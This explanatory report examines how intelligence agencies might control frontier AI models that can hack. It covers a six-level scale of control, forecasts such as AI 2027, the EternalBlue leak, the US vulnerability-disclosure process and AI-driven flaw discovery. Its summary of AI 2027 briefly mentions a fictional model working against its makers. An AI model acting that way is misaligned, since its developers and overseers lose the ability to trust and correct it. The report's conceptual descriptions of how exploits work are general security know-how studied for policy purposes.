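# Hacking ability in frontier AI models and control by intelligence agencies

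## What it would mean for an intelligence agency to control an AI model

Signals-intelligence agencies intercept communications and break codes for governments. The best known are the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ. Much of their work is now hacking, which they do in secret and alongside military units with the same skills.

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, can now do some hacking with little human help. Private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make these models and sell access to the public. A company could therefore own a product that breaks into systems about as well as an intelligence agency's own hackers do. The question is whether the agency would then take over the product.

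Control of a model could range from buying a subscription to sending people to remove the only copy. The news at the end of 2026 falls somewhere in between. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the three companies had told the NSA of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and that the Trump administration had asked them to pause the work. It was unclear whether all of them did. Nothing in the account suggests that the government took any company's model.

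### Flaws, and the code that uses them

Suppose a small company sells a program that lets dental patients see their records online. A patient logs in and notices that the address of her page ends in 1041. She changes the number to 1042 and gets a stranger's records, because the program checks that she has logged in but not whether the records are hers. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone break in.

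One curious patient does little damage, but someone else could write a twenty-line script that requests every record number from 1 to 50,000 and saves the results. The script is an exploit, meaning code or a method that uses a flaw. The flaw is called a zero-day as long as the software's maker doesn't know about it, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. When the maker finds out, it sends the clinics a patch, in this case a line or two of code that checks the record number against the patient's account. The patch protects clinics that install it from this flaw, but clinics that delay may be at greater risk than before, since anyone can now compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

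If a foreign ministry's staff clinic runs the same program, the flaw is useful to an agency that wants to know which officials are ill, but only while nobody tells the maker. Clinics at home run the program too, though, and an agency whose job includes protecting them should tell the maker. *The Equities Process*, from IPCO, the office that oversees Britain's use of surveillance powers, describes GCHQ's procedure for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret or disclose it. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* reports that Ian Levy, then technical director of GCHQ's defensive arm, said the default was to disclose. The American counterpart is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

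Both procedures deal with flaws one at a time, whereas a model can keep finding new ones. The patch makes the script useless, but the model that wrote it can go on to the next program. The same model also drafts letters and fixes bugs, quite possibly for the company that makes the dental software, so a government that restricted it as a weapon would also be taking an ordinary product off the market.

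### The agencies and what they may do

The NSA collects foreign signals intelligence and protects military and other sensitive government systems, and it produces the codes that secure US weapons. NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* says that the agency also "enables computer network operations" and places it within the Department of War, which has been the Pentagon's second official name since September 2025. US law allows the NSA to gather information only about foreign powers, organizations and persons and about international terrorists. When it compels American service providers to help it collect communications inside the country, it needs the approval of a special surveillance court.

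These powers allow an agency to collect intelligence but not to tell a software company what it may release. An agency that wants a say over a company's model therefore needs a contract, the company's agreement, or an order from the president or from a department that can give one.

US Cyber Command is the military command for cyber operations. Rudd (2026) told senators in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* that its three missions are to defend the nation against malicious hackers, to run and defend the department's own networks, and to support other military commands with "full spectrum cyber operations," which include attacks. Its legal basis also differs from the NSA's. Cyber Command acts under the part of US law that governs the armed forces and a classified presidential memorandum on cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

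General Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, which officials call the "dual hat". The Trump administration considered splitting the job but gave up because the task was too complex, according to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader*. Rudd defends the arrangement by saying it speeds up decisions. Under a 2026 executive order, the NSA Director decides which AI models count as "covered frontier models". This makes the dual hat awkward, because the officer whose agency judges a model's danger also commands some of the people with the most use for it.

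Britain divides the work differently. GCHQ is a foreign-focused spying agency, and the Foreign Secretary signs its warrants, according to a UK government guide to national security. Its National Cyber Security Centre is responsible for defense. Attacks are the job of the National Cyber Force, which GCHQ has shared since 2020 with the Ministry of Defence, the Secret Intelligence Service and a defense laboratory. The force's commander answers to a general and to the head of GCHQ, according to the National Cyber Force's *About us*.

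Three civilian bodies also matter. The first is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which can order federal civilian agencies to fix flaws in their networks. Only CISA can do this, as FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out in defending the agency. But CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives* notes that the orders don't apply to national security systems or to certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The orders also don't bind AI companies.

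The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the US Commerce Department, tests AI models. For most of 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In May 2026 NIST, its parent institute, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were still running, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier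 AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The center is small for that workload. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. As of November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

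The British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organization inside the science and technology department. It tests leading models before their release and informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries. It too works by agreement with the companies, but voluntary testing can still get results. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025.

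### Weights, and who holds them

A trained model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights until the model answers well. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model.

Most users never have access to the model's weights. They send a request to the developer's data center and receive an answer. The developer can record the request, refuse it, close the account, or replace the model overnight. These powers concern an intelligence agency far more than someone who wants help with a letter, because the agency's request may name the system it is trying to enter, and the identity of that system is secret.

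If an agency has the weights on its own machines, nobody outside can see its requests or cut off its access. Its staff can also train the model further, for instance to stop it from refusing to write exploits. In intermediate arrangements, a developer installs a copy on a government network under a contract that specifies what each side may do with it.

Weights can be copied like any other file, however, so a company that gives an agency a copy still has the original and can keep selling access to it. For the agency to be the only holder, every other copy would have to be deleted or made unusable, and the company's staff would have to refrain from training another model. This is not realistic for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights. Open-weight models also aren't far behind closed ones in hacking ability. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones matched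 closed models released four to seven months before them.

### Six degrees of control

The scale below is this report's own, and no agency or company uses it. It runs from the least control to the most.

1. The agency uses the model as a customer. A police force buys the same vans that a plumber buys. It gets the vans, and no say over what the factory builds next.
2. The agency tests the model before release. A government safety office crashes a new car into a wall to see what happens to the dummies. It learns how the car behaves, and learns it early, but a test doesn't in itself carry the power to stop the sale.
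3. The agency sees significant findings first. A builder who digs up a Roman mosaic has to ring the county archaeologist before telling the newspaper. The builder keeps the digger. In the same way, a company might have to show the agency a new method of attack while keeping the model that found it.
4. The agency decides on release or users. A medicines regulator decides whether a drug goes on sale and who needs a prescription for it. The manufacturer still owns the recipe and still makes the pills.
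5. The agency limits the work to cleared people. Airport shops beyond the security gate hire and pay their own staff, but a person who fails the background check can't work there.
6. The agency has sole custody. A police evidence room has one bag, one key and a log of everyone who opens it. At this point the agency holds the only usable copy of the model and decides every use, as it does with a secret exploit.

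An agency needn't move through these levels of control in order. It could demand to see a company's findings without having tested the model itself, and it could be a customer of one company while delaying another company's release. A private copy of the weights doesn't by itself give an agency the highest level of control. If the company sells the same model to banks and hospitals, the agency is still a customer.

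The scale measures what an agency gets, regardless of how it gets it. A company that holds back a model because the NSA asked it to has still let the NSA decide, at least that time. The difference between a request and an order becomes clear when a company later refuses.

It also matters which agency is involved. A test by CAISI is civilian, and counts as control by an intelligence agency only to the extent that such an agency takes part or sees the results. The distinction is unclear in practice, since NIST says that CAISI coordinates its evaluations with the intelligence agencies, among others.

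The last step, sole custody, is the largest because it leaves the company with nothing to sell. In the first five, the company still owns a model and can hope to earn money from it, even if only from approved customers.

### Wanting control, getting it, and deserving it

People who argue about this subject tend to conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that the agencies will want control over these models, that they will get it, and that they should have it.

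There is already some evidence that the NSA wants this kind of control. Drawing on Reuters, 정 (2026) reported in the Korean news article *美 NSA, AI 기업에 "암호 해독 연구 일시 중단" 요청* that the NSA was considering whether to require security clearances for researchers who work on code-breaking and whether to have the companies submit important results to it first. Those are degrees 5 and 3, respectively. The motive is less clear. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. An agency with that fear could want to slow the work down and guard it without wanting to use the model for its own attacks. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside, and an agency that both spies and defends may well have both.

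It is harder to establish whether the government has obtained such control. VandeHei also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". The article compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If that is right, the government has already reached degree 4 in some cases. But the article doesn't name the models or the officials, so for now the claim rests on one reporter's private conversations.

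Control over any one company may also not be enough. OpenAI and Anthropic stated in December 2026 that their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. If an agency had restricted access to one company's work, the other company would still have had its own.

Whether agencies should have control depends on the consequences and on trust. VandeHei called the government's handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking", and argued that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to probe the top models for dangers. CAISI's budget lends some support to that claim about the NSA. However, Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts insist that controls on research would hurt national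 security. The companies have an obvious interest in saying so, but the independent experts have less of one.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. They may expect the agencies to get control and dread it, or think that the agencies should have control but doubt that they can get it. The following cases bear mostly on the first two claims, because they record what agencies asked for and what companies gave up or kept. They bear only indirectly on the third. A case may show that an agency handled a secret badly, but not who would have handled it better.

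## Forecasts that hacking ability would bring the agencies in

By the time the US government asked AI companies to pause their code-breaking work in late 2026, forecasters had been predicting for more than two years that national-security officials would intervene in those companies. The best-known forecasts all mention hacking, but few depend on it. Forecasters more often expect officials to act because a foreign state steals a model or because AI in general has become alarming.

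### Two timetables

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest of these predictions in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, the chapter on government in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that the United States would never let a startup build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He expected models to improve, with the first terrifying demonstrations of what AI could do coming along the way, until scientists, executives and officials agreed that superintelligence was close. Around 2026 or 2027, people in the Pentagon and Congress would start asking whether the country needed a new Manhattan Project, and the country would get one between late 2026 and 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

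Aschenbrenner didn't think this had to mean literal nationalization. The companies might have the same relationship with the Defense Department as Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and they could sell civilian versions once the most dangerous period was over. That is at least degree 5 on the scale of control, because only heavily vetted people would do the research, but it isn't sole custody. He wanted the "intelligence community" to help guard the models but didn't single out the NSA.

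Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI, published a more detailed timetable, AI 2027, with four co-authors in April 2025. It is a story, with dates, about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In late 2026 the Defense Department starts buying much more from OpenBrain, including help with cyber operations, though the department's bureaucracy slows this down. In February 2027 the company shows its new model, Agent-2, to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. When someone raises the possibility of nationalizing OpenBrain, the president's advisers from the tech industry talk him out of it, and he only adds security requirements to the Pentagon contract.

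Then Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. In May the contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models. Some foreigners lose their jobs or access. So do some employees who sympathize with AI safety, because officials fear they might become whistleblowers. By August the government is wiretapping employees. It also has a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to take other companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. In October a committee of company and government representatives begins to manage OpenBrain.

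The government in this story goes from degree 1 to degree 5 in about six months, and the October committee also gives it something like degree 4. It doesn't reach degree 6 before the story splits into two endings, and it couldn't have sole custody of Agent-2 anyway because China has a copy. Britain does worse because OpenBrain, which had promised to share its models with the UK AI Security Institute before deployment, counts only public release as deployment. The institute therefore never sees the models that the company keeps for itself. An agency with a similar testing agreement could miss the models that matter most.

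Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. They warned that their forecast was much better grounded through the end of 2026 than afterward, when nearly all the government intervention takes place. Even at publication, their median dates for AI that matches humans across the board were somewhat later than 2027, which they considered the single most likely year.

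Their estimates have shifted since then. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, estimated when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The organization's next update brought its dates slightly closer again. These dates are for programming ability and don't directly predict what officials will do. But officials in the story react to what the models can do, so a delay in the models would presumably delay their response too.

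The Pentagon contracts came sooner than in the scenario. Anthropic signed one worth $200 million in July 2025, as FutureSearch noted in a comparison of the scenario with events. Apparently a defense ministry will sign such contracts before AI models are nearly superhuman at hacking.

### Hacking, theft and general alarm

Aschenbrenner said little about hacking as a reason for the government to take over. He mentioned a model "autonomously hacking critical systems" as one example of a frightening demonstration, alongside a model that helps novices make biological weapons. He gave much more weight to theft. He thought it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese infiltration at the AI companies would be a major part of what set off the government project, and that the need for security was in some sense enough by itself to require the project.

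Hacking plays a larger part in *AI 2027*. The training that teaches OpenBrain's models to write code and browse the web also makes them good hackers, so the company gets this ability even if it doesn't seek it. When officials see Agent-2, its hacking interests them most. Agent-2 is slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, but thousands of copies can look for flaws at once, faster than defenders can respond. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. The president still holds off on major action, and only the theft brings intelligence staff into the company. The October committee has other causes. A leaked memo suggests that the newest model is working against its makers, and officials worry about job losses and OpenBrain's growing power.

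One of the co-authors, Dean (2025), defined a model's "hacking horizon" in *Security Forecast* as the length of hacking task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a top team of five professionals would need. He forecast that the leading American company's best internal model would reach 50 minutes at the end of 2025, 5 hours at the end of 2026 and 400 hours by August 2027. Four hundred hours for five people is 2,000 person-hours, so he describes the August 2027 model as able to do as much in one eight-hour day as 250 top hackers.

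Dean extrapolated the figures up to 2026 from Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions. After that, the model would have solved every problem in the set, so he assumed instead that hacking would improve in step with AI's ability to speed up AI research. The 400-hour figure therefore has no support independent of the story's account of AI research. He attributes the government's intervention to both the theft and the growing appeal of what the models can do.

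Scott Alexander made the most direct prediction in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He is a blogger who helped write the scenario, but he was speaking only for himself. He expected AI to scare people with hacking before bioterrorism, because models were already improving especially fast at coding, hackers don't need laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. If AI mastered cyberwarfare, he wrote, there would be "intense pressure for government to step in". This is a weaker prediction than government control, and he doesn't name an agency there.

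### The argument in four steps

None of these writers sets out the argument from hacking to state control in full, but it can be pieced together from what they wrote:

1. A model that hacks as well as the best humans gives a decisive military advantage.
2. Rival states will get the same ability.
3. AI companies can't guard their models against those states.
4. So the state steps in and takes control.

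The claim about military advantage is the hardest to check. Defense officials in *AI 2027* wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", but hacking has played a smaller role in real wars so far. Russian cyber operations became much cruder within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, according to Just Security, which cited Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The Russians had used up their initial technical resources, which autonomous hacking agents might keep replacing, so the decline doesn't necessarily show that hacking matters less in war than people expected. Outsiders will rarely learn whether it does, because successful operations stay secret. They can more easily check whether officials believe in the advantage, since contracts and orders leave a record. That belief is probably enough to make officials act.

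The claim about rivals is easier to test because researchers can measure China's public models, including those with open weights, though a secret model might be better. Most assessments hold that China either has comparable hacking models already or will have them in slightly less than a year, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. If China would have to steal the ability, guarding American weights matters a great deal. If Chinese companies can build it themselves, guarding the weights would delay China by a few months at most, and stronger evidence for the claim about rivals would weaken the case for custody.

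Security specialists largely agree that AI companies protect their models poorly. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that participants in expert meetings in January 2026 worried that many AI companies still had security closer to that of a university or a startup. Dean reports that in a poll at a November 2024 workshop, 21 of 27 respondents expected a state to steal a leading American model's weights before 2030. Seventeen thought that no company would protect its weights against the most capable states without legal pressure and government help. People who attend AI security workshops are likely to be more worried than most, so the exact shares don't mean much.

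A theft that became public would confirm their fears, but years without one would be only weak evidence against them, because a theft could go undiscovered. In a smaller poll, ten specialists put the chance that the US government would discover a theft within a month at about 47% on average.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the government would be better at security than the company and no milder measure would be enough. Fifteen of the 27 respondents at the 2024 workshop doubted that the government could bring a leading AI developer up to the highest level of security within six months, even as its top defense priority and with a budget above $100 billion. The ten specialists also gave only a 33% chance that officials who learned that China had stolen a strong hacking model would urgently try to reach that level within six months. That estimate counts against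 forecasts in which a theft brings the agencies in. Dean allowed for it by assuming a slower response of about a year.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, accept much of the argument but reject its conclusion. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their list of possible "superweapons" includes an AI cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, and they think militaries want models with such abilities. But they don't predict when a takeover would happen or which agency would carry it out, and they advise against one. They argue that a government project to build superintelligence would be visible from satellites and that China would sabotage it before it could finish.

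Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that anyone can keep model weights safe from a superpower. Doing so could take years of extreme effort and would mean removing the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They would rather protect weights against terrorists and rogue insiders, require model testing by law, and make developers partly liable for serious misuse. If they are right that superpowers will steal the weights anyway, sole custody would take away the companies' business without keeping the model from China.

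Signals-intelligence agencies would still have plenty to do under this plan, which relies on states spying on one another's AI projects and sabotaging the dangerous ones. A zero-day in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies, according to the plan. An agency could do that work without controlling any American company's model.

### Control without ownership

Some critics of Aschenbrenner's essay expected "soft nationalization", in which the government gets what it wants from AI companies without owning them. Their main reason was that the government cares about a few uses of AI, such as hacking and weapons, and has little to gain from running the rest of the business. It can use contracts, inspections and limits on customers instead. They also argued that buying or seizing companies as large as Google or Microsoft would be extremely expensive and lead to lawsuits.

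The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* laid this out as a sequence of steps in mid-2026. First the government uses reports and tests to see what the companies are doing. Then it attaches conditions to releases, for instance by deciding who may use a model with dangerous cyber abilities. Classified projects, secure facilities and priority for government work come next. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if these steps fail or a crisis hits. On this report's scale, the sequence starts around degree 2 and passes through degree 4 to degree 5.

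Hacking ability is one of several things that could speed up government control of frontier AI. According to the Cairo Review, this could happen if a model crossed a recognized danger threshold, in hacking or another field, especially if its developer admitted that a general release would be unsafe. Washington might also take more control if it learned of a major advance too late, if the military came to depend on the models, or if China made a breakthrough.

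The essay says that soft nationalization is "already underway" and cites the year's disputes over Anthropic's models as evidence. It appeared during those disputes, so the claim is partly a description of them and only partly a forecast. The term is also broad enough to cover a purchase, a test and a ban, so almost any government action would seem to confirm the claim. The prediction that the companies will stay in private hands is easier to test, because a single seizure would refute it.

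*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario from AI Futures Project, describes a case of extensive partial control in which hacking is not the cause. A company withdraws a model in mid-2027 after an incident in an intensive care unit. The White House sends more federal overseers into the AI companies, and Congress makes the companies give their model weights to the Department of Energy for security tests. The department, which is civilian but looks after nuclear weapons, gets a copy of every leading model. The companies keep their own copies, so this is a strong form of degree 2.

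These forecasts are closer to Aschenbrenner's than the word "nationalization" suggests, since Boeing, which he uses as a comparison, is a private company. They differ over whether the AI companies would merge into one national effort and put civilian sales second until the danger passed. As of December 2026, the leading companies are still separate and sell to the public, though the period his forecast covers runs until 2028.

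## How agencies hold hacking tools today: the EternalBlue case

Intelligence agencies have had sole custody of individual exploits for decades, though none appears to have sole custody of a frontier model. The best-documented of these exploits is EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers. The NSA kept it secret for about five years and then lost control of it. Within three months of its publication, other people had used it to attack hospitals, shipping companies and government offices.

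### A Windows flaw, kept and lost

EternalBlue exploited a mistake in the code that lets Windows computers share files over a network. When one computer sends another a certain list of file attributes, Windows calculates how much memory the list needs and then copies the list into that space. A malformed list made Windows calculate too small a number, so the copy spilled into neighboring memory. An attacker could use this to plant instructions that Windows would run with full control of the machine. The attacker needed no password, and the machine's user didn't have to click on anything.

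The NSA used EternalBlue for five years, according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, which drew on Washington Post reporting. One former official called the intelligence it produced "unreal". Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so serious that they should tell Microsoft, the Post reported in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017). According to another account in the Post, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable" if a target noticed the exploit and used it against the United States, because the department also ran Windows.

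In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a first batch of NSA tools for breaking into equipment from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. Fortune (2016) reported that some officials in Washington suspected an insider like Edward Snowden and others suspected a Russian break-in at NSA headquarters, but that the investigators discounted both theories. The government has never publicly explained how the tools got out.

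It is also unclear when the NSA learned that EternalBlue was among them. Once it knew, it privately warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On May 12, a program called WannaCry began using it to spread between unpatched computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. SC Magazine reported more than 300,000 infected computers, and Fortune (2017) reported infections in some 150 countries. NotPetya followed in June. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. The security company Flashpoint (2017) counted both among the year's most memorable attacks because they were so destructive and spread so fast. The US government later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

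Until the theft, the NSA had degree 6 control of EternalBlue, as far as it knew. Microsoft could have ended that control with a patch, but it didn't know about the vulnerability.

The NSA's warning to Microsoft gave WannaCry's victims two months to install the patch, but an earlier warning could have given them five years. The agency also never told the public how serious the flaw was, according to Goodin in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. Agencies usually have a good reason to stay silent, since a loud warning prompts attackers to study the patch. That reason was weaker here because the people most likely to misuse the flaw already had a working exploit.

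### Who decides which flaws to keep

The NSA's two jobs, spying and defense, conflict whenever the people it spies on and the people it protects use the same software, as they did with Windows. The US government handles this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. According to *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the hacking newsletter Zero Day, the process dates from 2010. Officials revealed it only in 2014, while denying a report that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a severe flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told the newsletter that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and that it reviewed its own. If the NSA used EternalBlue for five years, it probably started in that period, when no other agency would have reviewed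 the decision to keep the flaw secret.

Six months after WannaCry, the White House published a new charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). The review board has members from the Departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department, and the NSA also provides the secretariat. The board has no members from software companies or the public.

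An agency that discovers a zero-day sends the secretariat a description and a recommendation. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies, which then have five days to say whether the flaw affects their work. If the agencies can't agree, the board votes. If it votes to disclose the flaw, the agency that found it has seven business days to disclose it. If the board votes to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign state are using the flaw. The board can also choose something in between, such as telling only a few organizations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

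The charter lists four kinds of considerations:

- **Defense.** How widely do people use the product, how likely are others to find the flaw, how much harm could it do, and would a patch reach the machines that need it?
- **Intelligence, police work and military operations.** How valuable is the flaw, and could the agency get the same results some other way?
- **Business.** What would happen to the government's relations with industry if companies learned that it had known?
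- **Allies.** What would happen to relations with other countries?

The government is supposed to disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. But the charter has no formula for weighing the considerations against each other, and it would be hard to write one. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to estimate the risk from its own flaws, because other manufacturers build its code into medical devices and banking machines without its knowledge. With EternalBlue, the case for disclosing the flaw and the case for using it would both have been extremely strong, since nearly every office in the world used Windows and the tool was one of the NSA's best.

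Two exemptions weaken the process. Agencies don't have to submit flaws they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a similar understanding. They only report the number of these flaws.

Officials used to say that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews, without saying how many that was. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives the first official count. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were ones the board had kept secret in an earlier year. Nobody in the intelligence agencies records how many of the 39 the makers then patched. The law requires such counts for every year since 2018, but as of early 2025 the government had released only this one.

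If 39 was 90% of what the board reviewed that year, it kept only about four. Either the stock of reviewed flaws grows slowly or many flaws come in through the exemptions, and one number isn't enough to tell which. The balance between disclosing and keeping flaws could also change without anyone noticing, because the reporting duty is the only part of the process that Congress has written into law. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies keep a flaw unless there is a reason to disclose it.

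### Buying exploits, and the Trenchant case

Agencies buy some of their hacking tools. When encryption keeps them from reading a suspect's messages, they can break into the phone itself. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) explains that demand for tools that do this has created a market. A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone's operating system can report it to the maker, perhaps for a reward, or sell it to a broker or defense contractor, usually for more. The contractor turns the flaw into a tool that works reliably on many versions of the phone and repairs the tool when updates break it. Buyers often pay in installments that stop if the maker patches the flaw, so the seller bears much of the risk of early discovery.

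A seller who wants to sell the same flaw to several customers will ask each to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and in the United States that agreement exempts the flaw from review. The review board can therefore skip the flaws that the most outsiders know about. An agency that buys a flaw this way also doesn't have sole custody of it, because the seller still has a copy and other governments may have one too.

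Hacking tools can also be stolen from the companies that sell them. Trenchant, a division of the American defense contractor L3Harris, makes hacking tools for the US government and a few close allies. Its general manager, Peter Williams, an Australian, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, he took at least eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises the Russian government as a customer. The broker promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The department estimated the company's loss at $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to more than seven years in prison.

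Williams had access through his job, so he didn't need to break in. That is a problem for degree 5 on the scale of control, which relies on background checks to keep dangerous work safe. A check can exclude people with suspicious contacts or large debts, but Williams ran the business. His case may not have been the last such loss. Schneier on Security (2026), the newsletter of the security writer Bruce Schneier, included an item in April 2026 on the possible leak of a US government tool for hacking iPhones.

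### How long a flaw stays secret

Even without a theft, somebody else may find the same flaw. NSA officials have used the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for flaws that they think only the agency can exploit. Keeping a flaw in Windows or the iPhone secret is much easier to justify if it is one of these.

RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, tried to measure how often rediscovery happens. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), its researchers Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart obtained data from a private group on more than 200 exploits it had developed between 2002 and 2016, then checked which of the underlying flaws had become public. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years after the group found it. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about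 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile. Zero Day notes that the US government had access to this set through a seller, so the government's own flaws may last about as long.

A foreign agency that found one of these flaws and also kept it secret would not appear in the study's data, so the true rate of rediscovery was probably above 5.7%.

Suppose outsiders rediscover a share *r* of a secret stockpile each year. The share that is still secret after *t* years is

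(1 − *r*)^*t*.

At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, an agency that starts with 100 secret exploits still has about 75 after five years (0.943⁵ ≈ 0.75). If *r* rose to an assumed 50%, the agency would have 50 left after one year, 25 after two, and about 3 after five. To keep 100, it would have to find or buy 50 new ones a year instead of about six.

The formula treats every flaw as equally easy to find, but outsiders find the easy ones early, and those that remain tend to last longer than it predicts. The formula also leaves out other reasons an exploit can stop working. If rediscovery at 5.7% a year were the only reason, the average flaw would last about 17 years, far longer than RAND observed. Part of the difference is that software makers sometimes rewrite the faulty code for unrelated reasons and unknowingly remove the flaw.

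At a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, EternalBlue had about a 75% chance of getting through its five years without being rediscovered, but the NSA lost it to theft. The formula doesn't cover theft, because a thief can take the whole stockpile in one day.

### What happens to a stockpile when models find flaws in bulk

Nobody seems to have repeated RAND's study now that AI models can find flaws, but there are signs that *r* has gone up. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, gives the example of the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy, who had heard roughly what an unpublished flaw was about. His AI agents found it from that alone, before the patch was public. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites, were secretly preparing a patch for a critical flaw that several groups had found using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Dan Lorenc's team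 heard only that something was coming in PHP and found the flaw independently the same night, according to a post by Lorenc that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *The Hackening*.

These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because both searchers had a hint. It's much easier to find a flaw when you know there is one, and a stockpile gives outsiders no hints as long as it stays secret. But several groups had already found the PHP flaw with the same model, which suggests that people who give the same model the same code will tend to find the same mistakes. An agency that finds its flaws with a commercial model should therefore expect the model's other customers to find many of them too.

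The number of searches also matters. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been publicly disclosed in 2026 by November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 in a single monthly release in July. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) attributes a measurable change in the pace of discovery to AI. The same research found that flaws discovered by AI are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google*. EternalBlue let attackers do this, so the models seem especially good at finding the kind of flaw that agencies most want to keep.

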